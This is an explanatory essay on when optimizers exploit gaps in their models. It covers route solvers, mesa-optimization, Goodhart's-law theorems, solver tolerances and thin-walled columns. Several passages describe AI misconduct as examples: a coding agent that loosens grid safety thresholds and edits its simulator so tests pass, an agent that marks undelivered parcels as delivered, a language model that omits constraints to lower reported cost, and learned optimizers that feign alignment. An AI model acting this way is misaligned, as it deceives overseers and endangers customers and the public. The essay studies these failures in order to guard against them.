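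In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from a large collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. The courier's solver fits this description, with one list, one computer and ten minutes. The proposal is weakest where people connect the services, since several bounded programs in a loop can do what none of them does alone.

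### Plans that other people carry out

A program that never acts can still give instructions. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, describes a very capable language model with no memory, no goals and no plans that outlast a single answer. Its owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a few lines of code that would ask it for a list of ideas, ask it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs. The owner declines to run the code, but in a version where the owner runs it, the programs copy and improve one another until they form something far more capable than the original model. The model suggested a program that acts on its own because that was a good answer to the question, and nothing in the story requires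 the model to want the result.

Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it then suggests using a different model. The essay concludes that the danger lies in strong optimization over general tasks, and that agents are only the most accessible way of doing damage. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objects that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definition. The story isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it describes a possible mechanism, and the owner's refusal is a weak safeguard now that people routinely let AI agents run the code the agents write.

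The mechanism works only if the output is something a computer will execute, or instructions broad enough to direct people in many kinds of work. The courier's driver reads twelve addresses and drives to them, and no ordering of those addresses amounts to a program.

A milder form of the same objection exposes a gap in the argument from the four destinations. A solver that returns a whole itinerary doesn't need to visit the hub, but the itinerary may still pass through it. On the original map, the only way to B, C or D is through the hub, so a one-shot planner with randomly drawn rewards would send the traveller there three times in four, as often as an agent making the journey would go there. Producing the plan in one go removes the planner's reason to gather options for itself, but the plan can still gather them for whoever carries it out. In the courier's model, the van can pass through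 only streets and customers' doors, so the closest thing to a hub is a well-placed junction, but a richer model could contain much more valuable hubs.

### Searching for programs instead of schedules

The possible results of a search depend on what it searches through. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) discusses machine learning, in which a learning algorithm searches through possible settings of a neural network's parameters. Most networks found this way, such as image classifiers, do no searching of their own. But some settings could produce a network that runs an optimization algorithm internally. The learning algorithm would then be the "base optimizer" and the network a "mesa-optimizer", which may pursue a different objective. Safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer.

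Demski and Garrabrant extend the worry to any search through a space rich enough to contain agents. Such a search might return an agent whose goals differ from the objective, and that agent would have a reason to appear to share it. The space of delivery routes contains no agents. A verified route can be poor, but it can't pursue a goal or behave differently when checked.

The reply fails once a firm searches for a planner instead of a route, as the courier would if it trained a neural network to produce routes. Restricting the network's output to lists of addresses still limits what it can do, but nobody can assume that it simply minimizes driving time. The same caution applies to FormuEvo, the evolutionary search for faster formulations, because it also returns programs. A short formulation is easier to trust than a large trained network, though, because it leaves little room for a hidden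 optimizer and a reviewer can check what it sends to the solver.

### Why users turn tools into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would push people to replace tool AI, which only gives advice, with agent AI, which acts. A person has to read a tool's answer and carry it out, so a rival that lets its software act directly is faster and cheaper. An agent can also improve in ways that a tool can't, because it chooses which data to collect and which experiments to run.

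Delivery firms face some of this pressure. Idle vans cost UPS so much that the company has a clear motive to remove any pause for human approval. Yet approving routes automatically gives the solver no new kinds of output. The system changes more when a firm also has it negotiate delivery times with customers, hire temporary drivers and adjust prices. Each addition may pay for itself, and none need be an obvious step from tool to agent. Gwern's argument therefore doesn't refute the claim that a route solver has no reason to seek power, but it is a good reason to doubt that firms will keep using software with such tight limits.

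### Where the argument stops: planning investments

The courier's solver has no reason to seek power, and its plans give it none, as long as four conditions hold:

- The search chooses only among outputs that can't run or act by themselves.
- The score for each run ignores the effects on later runs.
- The model contains nothing that stands for the solver, its operators or widely useful resources such as money.
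- Whoever carries out the plan treats it as a route and can refuse it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar distinction, though it warns against strong optimization. It argues that pursuing an imperfect objective too hard can lead to irreversible loss of control, but the last step of its argument applies to agentic, general-purpose AI. The courier's objective is also imperfect, but pursuing it too hard produces a bad route.

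A long-range investment model meets some of these conditions but not the third. It may cover twenty years and choose what to build, buy and borrow in each. Money in the model can earn more money, which makes it a hub. Suppose a fund starts with £1 million, earns 10% a year on whatever it reinvests, and has to buy as much as possible of some good in year twenty. The best plan is to reinvest everything until then, when the fund will hold £6.7 million, whether the good is hospitals, oil tankers or paintings. Turner and colleagues point to turnpike theory, a branch of economics in which researchers studied decades ago how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

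The solver gains nothing from a plan that builds up one firm's resources, since the money belongs to the firm. Such a plan may harm competitors or customers whom the model leaves out, and a regulator may need to step in, but the firm's managers remain in charge of the software.

Their position weakens if the model includes the managers themselves. Suppose a project will be worth £100 million unless the board cancels it, and the model assigns a 10% chance of cancellation to each of five annual reviews. The project's expected value is then $0.9^5\times 100$, or about £59 million. The firm could spend an extra £20 million on contracts that nobody can cancel, which would guarantee a net value of £80 million. An exact solver will recommend those contracts, with a proof that no permitted plan scores higher. Its plan would stop the operators changing course, even though the solver produces a single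 plan and has no interest in its own survival.

The board can still read the plan and strike out the contracts. It can also add a constraint that every contract must allow cancellation, which would rule out this plan in later runs. Neither safeguard works if the firm has connected the solver to software that signs the contracts automatically and the board learns of them only at the first review.

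## The case that stronger optimizers would exploit gaps in the model

The investment solver recommends contracts that nobody can cancel because its score puts no value on the board's freedom to change its mind. Critics of hard optimization expect the same thing to happen widely, with a strong enough search sacrificing anything its score leaves out. Several mathematical results give conditions under which this is true, but most narrow planning jobs fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

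### What happens to things the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose score counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. In the paper's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue ($a$), quality of engagement ($b$), diversity of content ($c$) and the well-being of the community ($d$). Because users' attention is finite, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100.

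Suppose each attribute starts at 5. That uses the whole budget, and the total of 20 is the highest possible. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers have the software maximize only the other two, with a floor of zero under everything:

$$\text{maximize } a+b \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2\le 100,\quad a,b,c,d\ge 0.$$

Any budget used for $c$ or $d$ lowers the score, so the software sets both to zero and raises $a$ and $b$ to $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total that the designers care about falls from 20 to 14.1.

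Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any such score, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the optimization converges. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the score includes. The workshop's best plan left no spare time on the saw for the same reason.

The size of the loss depends on the floor, the lowest value the omitted attribute can take. In a simpler case, a person values $a+c$, the software maximizes only $a$, and the budget is $a^2+c\le 100$. If $c$ cannot fall below 0, the software reaches $a=10$ and the person gets 10. If the floor is −800, it reaches $a=30$ and the person gets −770. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough. Their main condition is, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state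 that is either impossible or undesirable.

In this model, a verified constraint limits how bad an outcome can get. If the courier's file caps the driver's shift at nine hours, the solver may use all nine, but it can't use ten. Anything nobody thought to list is limited only by the law or the physical world.

The shared budget matters just as much. Suppose the scored attributes have a budget of 50 and the omitted ones have a separate budget of 50. Lowering $c$ and $d$ then frees nothing for $a$ and $b$. If the software leaves $c$ and $d$ alone, the total stays at 20 and there is no loss. If $a$ and $b$ had started at 3 and 4, optimizing them would have raised the total from 17 to 20. The software could still damage $c$ and $d$, but doing so would no longer raise its score. A delivery route draws on the driver's energy and the quiet of a street, which people outside the model also need, so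 it can use them up. It doesn't share a budget with the firm's computer security or the local hospital.

People can also change the score as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the score covers the attributes that matter most at the time, and the world changes slowly between revisions. Without the no-waste assumption, the best worst-case guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately. A firm that plans one day at a time easily meets the slow-change condition. But it will revise the score only if it notices the damage and cares about it, which is least likely when the damage falls on outsiders.

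### Errors in what the score does count

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection, from a 2026 review, that this model considers only scores that ignore some attributes completely. A score could instead respond to everything people care about, but too simply. Cross and colleagues therefore study scores that are right about most states of the world and wrong about a few. If the world has finitely many states and people regard none as perfect, a score that is wrong about even one state can be catastrophic, meaning that it leads to the worst state as optimization gets stronger.

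Their example is a railway junction where software controls two switches. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both at 0 because the trains collide. A score that matches these ratings for the first three settings but gives the collision 1.0 is correct for 75% of the settings, yet a maximizer using it causes a crash every time.

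This proves that a catastrophic score exists, but not that designers are likely to write one. If one of the four settings, picked at random, received a random score between 0 and 1, the collision would score highest only one time in forty. But twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings. If one setting in a thousand has a random score, about 1,049 are wrong, and the chance that none of them beats a correct score of 0.9 is about $10^{-48}$. A complete search is then practically certain to choose a setting whose score is wrong. Whether that causes a disaster depends on whether most settings cause collisions or only delays.

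A constraint can help more here than a better score. If the signalling system makes it impossible to turn both trains at once, the optimizer cannot select that setting, even if the score is wrong. This works because engineers can describe a collision in terms of switches, which is much easier than describing everything a society values.

### When the error's tail decides the result

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the score as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. What happens to $G$ as the optimizer accepts only options with higher and higher $M$ depends on the error's tail, which describes how quickly large errors become rare.

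Suppose a delivery plan truly saves between £0 and £100 a day, and the error in its reported saving is independent of the true one. The firm accepts only plans that report more than £$m$. For any $m$ above 100, a plan that truly saves £100 is more likely to qualify than a worthless one by the factor

$$\frac{P(\xi>m-100)}{P(\xi>m)}.$$

| Type of error | Factor at $m=200$ | Factor at $m=1{,}000$ | Factor at $m=10{,}000$ |
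|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation £50 | about 700 | about $10^{16}$ | over $10^{172}$ |
| Exponential, mean £50 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, tail proportional to $x^{-2.5}$ | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, stricter selection increasingly favours good plans. With exponential errors, it stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, very large mistakes are common enough to explain almost any extreme report, so good plans lose their advantage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in this last case, stricter selection raises the true value of the chosen plan at first, but the value eventually falls back to what a random choice would have achieved.

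Under one rough rule for errors with heavy tails, a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal makes it safe to select only down to about the top half of the options, and a correlation of 0.99 down to the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. An exact solver for a route with twelve stops selects one order out of 479,001,600, so it would be far outside the safe range if the errors in its score had heavy tails.

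If the goal has no upper limit, the effect of stronger selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, stronger selection raises the true value without limit. If the goal and the error both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score remains an excellent guide when the goal has the heavier tail. When the error's tail is heavier, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

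Bounded physical quantities matter because a bounded error has no long tail. A van's round can't take less than zero minutes, so a mistake in the data can flatter a route by no more than the route's real length. If the error never exceeds $c$ in either direction, then

$$G(\text{chosen})\ge M(\text{chosen})-c\ge M(\text{best})-c\ge G(\text{best})-2c,$$

where "best" means the option that is truly best. If a route's estimated time is never wrong by more than ten minutes, the solver's choice takes at most twenty minutes longer than the best route, however hard it searches. Software can help enforce such a limit by rejecting impossible inputs such as negative driving times. But the limit applies only to driving time. If the route passes a school at closing time and the van hits a child, the harm is far larger than any number of minutes, and the file doesn't record it at all.

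People's reactions can make errors much larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 settings underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best setting scored about 56,500 on the true goal, while the one the measure ranked first scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple model isn't compelling evidence about practice. The simulation does identify a risk that a test on past data would miss, because the software changes the people whose behaviour the data recorded.

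Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the two jointly follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, stronger selection still raises the goal without limit. They call this "benign" because the goal keeps improving, even though it becomes less correlated with the score among the top options. In their other case, the error follows a power law and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Stronger selection then pushes the goal towards its minimum, and does this faster when the error's tail is lighter.

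The danger therefore depends on whether the errors favour bad options, as omissions often do, as well as on whether they have a heavy tail. A workshop model that leaves out blade changes overrates exactly those plans that keep the saw running all week. That error is still at most a few hours, so the workshop's loss is limited even though the independence assumption fails.

### How much a designer would have to specify

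Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much broader claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. To be safe, such an objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want.

They measure catastrophe against two reference points. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score might change the world beyond recognition. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces the useless robot with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the random score with a course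 of events unrelated to human preferences. On this scale, a robot that knocks over a vase or a van that arrives late does some harm, but nothing close to a catastrophe.

The main theorem has four conditions:

- The agent has full knowledge of how the real environment works and maximizes its score there.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about that environment.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.
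- The value of outcomes is independent of which ones the agent can bring about.

In a simple case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, the number of bits that the objective must contain about people's preferences is at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, $v$ is the required probability of a safe result, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The fraction in front is roughly the number of alternatives the designer must list in case the first choice is impossible.

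If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the result must be safe 99% of the time, the bracket is about 9.8 bits. If an agent could reach only one outcome in a billion, the bound is 9.8 billion bits, or about 1.2 gigabytes, which is a practical amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent, including every future prompt and log file, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. For the bracket to reach even one terabyte, only about one outcome in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$ could be safe. The theorem doesn't prove that safe outcomes are this rare, which is an assumption about the world.

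At the other extreme, the courier's solver can return any order of stops, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is 1. The firm could specify an acceptable round by naming yesterday's, which takes 29 bits because there are fewer than $2^{29}$ possible orders.

The third condition is also unrealistic, since people can usually judge a new outcome by its resemblance to old ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. The bound stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But engineers often use groups that mix attainable and unattainable outcomes. "Every power line is within its rating" covers a very large number of detailed situations, and a competent operator can nearly always reach at least one of them. For such groups, $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and most of the burden disappears. Marklund and colleagues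 leave other kinds of generalization to future work, and for narrow domains that is the most important gap in their argument.

### An agent that maintains grid software

In their main example, which sounds narrow, an electricity company uses a coding agent to develop and maintain the software that manages its grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the system when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages. It also edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. Both parts of the score look good, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

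An incompetent agent would be safer, because one that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone find two that work together. The company could block this trick once it knew about it, for example by making the simulator read-only. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any known failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

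The example is hypothetical, though they compare it to reports of agents altering the tests that check their code. It is useful mainly for the contrast with an exact solver that sets the output of power stations on the same grid. The solver receives the thresholds as fixed numbers, whereas the agent can edit them, along with the simulator and perhaps the verifier. If the agent loosens the thresholds, a verifier that checks each plan against them will still issue valid certificates, but those certificates will no longer protect anything. The job is narrow in subject, but the agent's possible actions include running any program it can write.

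### Why limited capability can still be useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose an agent starts from a base distribution over plans, multiplies the probability of each by $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$, and rescales them to sum to 1. At $\lambda=0$ it follows the base distribution, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a hard optimizer. If some of the base plans really are better than others, then some objective and some positive $\lambda$ give a better result than using no information, however few bits of information the designer can supply.

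For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 499 change nothing and are correctly scored 0, and 500 save £100 and are correctly scored 1. The last plan is scored 4 because it appears to save £400, but it actually loses £1,000.

| Optimization pressure $\lambda$ | Average true saving |
|---|---|
| 0 | £49 |
| 0.5 | £56 |
| 1 | £43 |
| 2 | −£364 |
| No limit | −£1,000 |

The theorem guarantees that a useful setting exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A firm that could calculate the right-hand column would already know about the bad plan and could delete it. The same difficulty applies to choosing $q$ for a quantilizer.

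For exact solvers, the meaning of "capability" matters more than the choice of $\lambda$. Marklund and colleagues say that the usual ways to constrain an agent, such as keeping it close to a base policy or stopping its training early, limit how much it learns about its environment. Their catastrophic agent has full knowledge of the real environment. An exact solver like the courier's optimizes perfectly over its model but has no information beyond the file, so its capability in their terms is very low and it doesn't meet their first condition.

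### Does a limit on general-purpose AI apply to narrow systems?

Maier and colleagues argue for a firm limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. In their view, a trained system never fully satisfies its training objective, because its data, size and computing time are finite. The objective itself is also imperfect. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the point where more optimization becomes harmful. People also can't wait for the harm to appear and then fix it, because a power-seeking system would resist correction.

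The part about training doesn't apply to exact solvers. A certificate shows that the solver has satisfied its written objective to within a stated gap. This assurance is useful, but getting it also removes the imprecision that might otherwise have stopped the search before it reached a bad optimum.

The part about imperfect objectives does apply to narrow systems, but less strongly. A courier firm can compare planned and actual driving times every day and learn the usual size of the error. But a year of records is weak evidence about a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 rounds, and the firm may never record harm to other people. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect damaging fragility and harm to outsiders from narrow systems, but none to expect loss of control from a program with no incentive to resist correction. Even for general systems, the claim that harmful over-optimization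 is a plausible default is open to dispute, because nobody can be confident that the tail is heavy if it can't be measured.

### Blind and directed exploitation

These results describe two ways an optimizer can exploit a gap. In blind exploitation, a solver returns a solution that relies on an error because the error improves the score. In directed exploitation, a system uses information about something outside the formal model to score better.

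Suppose the courier's file lists a closed bridge as open. With no sign of the mistake in its data, the solver may send the van there because the bridge looks like a short cut. If the file wrongly listed an open bridge as closed, the route would avoid it and the firm would lose a few minutes. A hard search favours mistakes that make a plan look better than it is, so the chosen plan tends to perform worse than predicted.

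Blind exploitation gets worse as the number of options grows. If $N$ options had independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest error would be roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. That is about $6\sigma$ for the orderings of twelve stops and $35\sigma$ for those of 150. The largest error among real routes is much smaller because they share streets, and therefore many of the same errors. A faster computer doesn't make the problem worse once the solver has found the optimum.

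Now suppose the firm uses an AI agent that also handles delivery records, and scores it on the number of parcels marked as delivered by six. The agent has read old complaints and can tell which customers rarely check. It marks their parcels as delivered before six and has them dropped off the next day. No entry in the routing file is wrong, so correcting the file wouldn't help. If those customers started to complain, the agent could switch to others.

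Changing a fact in the world while keeping the formal model the same shows the difference between the solver and the agent. The solver returns the same route whether the bridge is open or closed, but the agent's behaviour changes when the customers' habits do. That sensitivity also makes agents useful, since an agent that reads about a closed bridge can avoid it.

Each correction to the constraints permanently removes one of a blind solver's mistakes, which is how the UPS team improved its routes. But with a directed system, a new constraint may just move the search to the next gap, including gaps the constraint writers never thought of. This kind of exploitation grows with the information the system has, and doesn't require a more complete search of the formal model.

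A firm can introduce directed exploitation without changing its solver. If a language model writes the constraints for the earlier problem of choosing which sites to open, and it is rewarded for a low reported cost, it can raise its reward by leaving out the capacity limits. It may also have learned in training which omissions reviewers tend to miss. The solver would then correctly prove that its plan is the cheapest the remaining constraints allow.

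## Solver tolerances and thin-walled structures

A constraint can fail even when the file states it correctly, because most solvers don't check it exactly. Suppose a gas company's model decides whether to open a pipeline. The switch variable $y$ is 1 if the pipeline is open and 0 if it is closed. Opening it costs £1 million, and the flow $x$ has to satisfy

$$x\le 10{,}000{,}000\,y.$$

Modellers call this a big-M constraint. The large number leaves the flow unrestricted when the pipeline is open, and $y=0$ stops the flow. But solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they accept any value of $y$ that is close enough to a whole number. If the solver accepts 0.00001 as zero, 100 units of gas can flow through a closed pipeline, and the model counts only £10 of the £1 million cost of opening it.

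### How the solver finds the leak

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for a leading commercial solver, gives the default tolerances as $10^{-5}$ for whole-number constraints and $10^{-6}$ for others. Without any tolerance, rounding errors could make the solver reject the true optimum. The manual says that the solver doesn't deliberately look for solutions that exploit this margin.

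Branch and bound can still find these solutions. Its first step ignores the rule that $y$ must be a whole number and, because opening the pipeline costs money, makes $y$ as small as the flow allows. For a flow of 100, that is 0.00001. The solver would split the problem at a value such as 0.3, but it doesn't split at 0.00001 because it already treats the pipeline as closed. Stopping the search early wouldn't prevent this blind exploitation, because the leak can appear at the first step.

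Practitioners call the result a trickle flow. They can detect one by rounding every switch to exactly 0 or 1, fixing it there and solving again for the flows. If the cost jumps or no feasible plan remains, the first answer relied on the tolerance. Gurobi also logs a warning about very large coefficients, but a modeller can accidentally hide these, for example by replacing one factor of a million with a chain of six factors of ten, which still allows the trickle flow.

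The leak is at most the big-M value times the tolerance, so the best way to limit it is to use a smaller big-M. If the pipeline can never carry more than 1,000 units, setting big-M to 1,000 cuts the leak to at most 0.01. AMPL's *Numerical accuracy*, a guide from a maker of modelling software, recommends keeping the value within 10,000 if possible, and never above one divided by the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to its minimum of $10^{-9}$ would reduce the leak just as much, but Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that this can make the solver much slower. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes another setting, which makes the solver look for plans that still work after rounding, though it doesn't always find one.

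A modeller can also state the rule directly as "if $y=0$, then $x=0$". This is often slower but more accurate, if the solver supports such rules. If it doesn't, the modelling software may convert the rule back into a big-M constraint. All these remedies make the constraint more accurate without requiring the solver to accept a worse plan.

### What a certificate adds

Tolerances also weaken the claim that a plan is optimal. According to Gurobi's manual, the company is "unable to provide a mathematical proof" that the solution returned for a problem with whole-number choices is optimal. Much of what people call exact optimization therefore finds the optimum only up to rounding.

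Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, designed a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. It is a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by one of a few rules. For the workshop that makes $x$ cabinets and $y$ desks, two lines are enough. Adding 2.25 times the saw limit ($3x+2y\le19$) to 0.25 times the finishing limit ($x+2y\le12$) gives

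$$7x+5y\le 45.75.$$

Since $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers, the left side is also a whole number, so it can't exceed 45. Five cabinets and two desks earn exactly 45, or £4,500, so no plan can do better. Harder problems also need a branching rule, which assumes each case in turn and drops the assumption once the proof has covered every case.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes an open-source solver with a mode that uses exact fractions and no tolerances. In this mode 0.00001 isn't treated as zero, so the pipeline can't leak. The solver can also write a certificate that a formally verified program can check. On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances, compared with 342 for the ordinary mode, and was about ten times slower. The proof of optimality generally doesn't cover presolving, the step that simplifies a problem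 before the search, but a separate check confirms that the final plan meets the original limits.

Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent programming errors. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) used proofs to check solvers that worked on parts of larger problems. The checks showed that Gurobi had wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four instances, and that SCIP's exact mode had returned four wrong results. Writing the proofs typically added about 11% to the running time, but checking them took almost six times as long as solving.

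Most of this computation goes into proving that no better plan exists. A safety check needs far less, because it only has to put the plan's numbers into each constraint, using exact arithmetic, to see whether the plan respects the limits.

Neither check detects a mismatch between the model and the real problem. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that the problem written in a certificate may not be the one the user meant to solve. *RPX* (2026), which certifies rewritten models supplied by AI agents, has the same limit.

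### Columns that buckle in two ways at once

Structural engineers found a gap in their model of the physics. A hollow column with thin walls can buckle globally, where the whole column bows sideways, or locally, where its walls ripple.

Suppose a designer has a fixed amount of steel per metre for a square tube of width $b$. A wider tube resists bowing better because the steel is further from the centre, but its walls are thinner and ripple sooner. For a perfect tube, standard formulas give a strength of

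$$P=\min\left(\alpha b^2,\ \frac{\beta}{b^4}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the steel and the length. The strength is greatest where the two terms are equal. A tube 10% wider than this would ripple at a load 32% lower, and one 10% narrower would bow at a load 19% lower. An optimizer looking for the lightest tube that can carry a given load therefore chooses the width at which both kinds of buckling happen together. The solution has no slack in either limit, like the workshop's best plan before the whole-number rule was added.

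Real columns are never perfectly straight, and the slide *Interaction of local and general buckling* explains how this weakens them. A slightly bent column bends further as soon as it carries a load, which squeezes one side harder. The walls on that side ripple early and lose stiffness. The loss of strength is greatest when a perfect column would buckle locally and as a whole at the same load.

*The interaction of local buckling and column failure* (Van der Neut, 1969) analysed an idealized column in which two flat plates carry the load and infinitely thin webs hold their edges in place. According to *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling* (Shen and Wadee, 2017), van der Neut found that when the plates buckle locally at nearly the same load as the whole column buckles, the loss of strength is significant and failure can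 be explosive. Either kind of buckling may be fairly harmless alone, since rippled plates can go on carrying load.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter supplied the general theory, beginning with a 1945 thesis. Koiter's method approximates a structure's energy near its buckling load. *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures* (2015) gives a formula of this kind for two coupled modes:

$$V=Ax^3+Bxy^2-p\,(Cx^2+Dy^2)+Ex_0x+Fy_0y.$$

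For a column, $x$ can stand for the size of the bow and $y$ for the size of the ripples. The imperfections present before loading are $x_0$ and $y_0$, and $p$ is the load minus the perfect column's buckling load. The capital letters are constants. Because $p$ multiplies both squared terms, both modes have the same buckling load, as in the optimized tube.

The strength loss is easy to find in a simple case where the bow is harmless by itself ($A=0$) and the walls start flat ($y_0=0$). Balancing the forces gives a bow of $x=Ex_0/(2pC)$, which grows as the load approaches the critical value. The walls give way when $Bx=pD$. Combining the two equations shows that the column fails short of its ideal load by

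$$|p|=\sqrt{\frac{BE\,x_0}{2CD}}.$$

Because of the square root, even tiny imperfections noticeably weaken the column. If a 1 mm bow reduces its strength by 20%, a 0.01 mm bow still reduces it by 2%, whereas a proportional rule would give 0.2%. Making the column ten times straighter removes only about two-thirds of the loss. Without the coupling term ($B=0$), there would be no loss. According to Shen and Wadee, Koiter and Pignataro later concluded that formulas of this type may overestimate the effect unless the imperfections are vanishingly small.

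Real losses in buckling strength can still be very large. Wright estimated in 1965 that a lattice dome in Bucharest failed at about 40% of the theoretical buckling load of a perfect dome. This shows how much imperfections can matter, but it isn't evidence that an optimizer made them worse.

*Mode Interaction in Structures* credits the British engineers J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt with a theory of coincident buckling modes, and in 1974 they warned about the dangers of structural optimization. The design that looks best assuming perfect manufacture may also lose the most strength when manufacture is imperfect. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues tested this idea on five aluminium panels designed by an optimizer that used the standard theory for perfect structures. They compressed each panel until it collapsed, and the buckling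 modes interacted significantly in every case.

The optimizer had met its verified buckling limits, but they were inadequate because each was set for one kind of buckling as if the other didn't exist.

This doesn't make the optimized column a bad choice. Shen and Wadee describe calculations by Maquoi and Massonnet for columns of equal weight with realistic imperfections. The true strength hardly changed for designs near the point where the two loads coincide. An optimized column may therefore be about as strong as similar designs, and the danger is that its designer expects it to be much stronger. For the same reason, moving the two loads slightly apart reduces strength very little.

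Engineers have mostly responded with better constraints and objectives. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames by an asymptotic approach* (2025) adds limits on a structure's behavior just after buckling and finds that they reduce its sensitivity to imperfections. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) minimize cost and sensitivity together. *Optimization of Imperfection-Sensitive Structures* (1989) treats imperfections as random and designs for reliability. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues allowed for an initial bow and tested the resulting panel in a laboratory.

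These methods need a realistic description of the imperfections, but Shen and Wadee find no real consensus on how to obtain it. They also warn that a current design method can overestimate the strength of some hollow columns, and they propose a corrected formula. Even a good constraint may therefore leave a smaller gap between the model and the real structure.

### Designs tuned to the expected disturbance

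Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that optimization, in both engineering and biology, often makes a system robust to the disturbances its designers planned for but very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. Their example is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. Given where sparks are likely to land, the optimizer arranges trees and firebreaks to maximize the average number of trees left standing.

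The best grid layouts put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Over 90% of the grid can then hold trees that survive an average spark, far more than with random planting. One tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones.

A smaller example shows the trade-off. Two woods cover 900 hectares each, and the owner can afford to divide them into twelve plots in total, with plots of equal size within each wood. A fire burns the plot where it starts, and nine fires in ten start in the west.

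| Plots in west and east | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the west | If 50% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 120 ha | 200 ha | 280 ha |
| 8 and 4 | 124 ha | 169 ha | 214 ha |
| 6 and 6 | 150 ha | 150 ha | 150 ha |

The first layout works best against the expected fires and worst against other fires. A gap in one eastern firebreak would also let a single fire burn 600 hectares.

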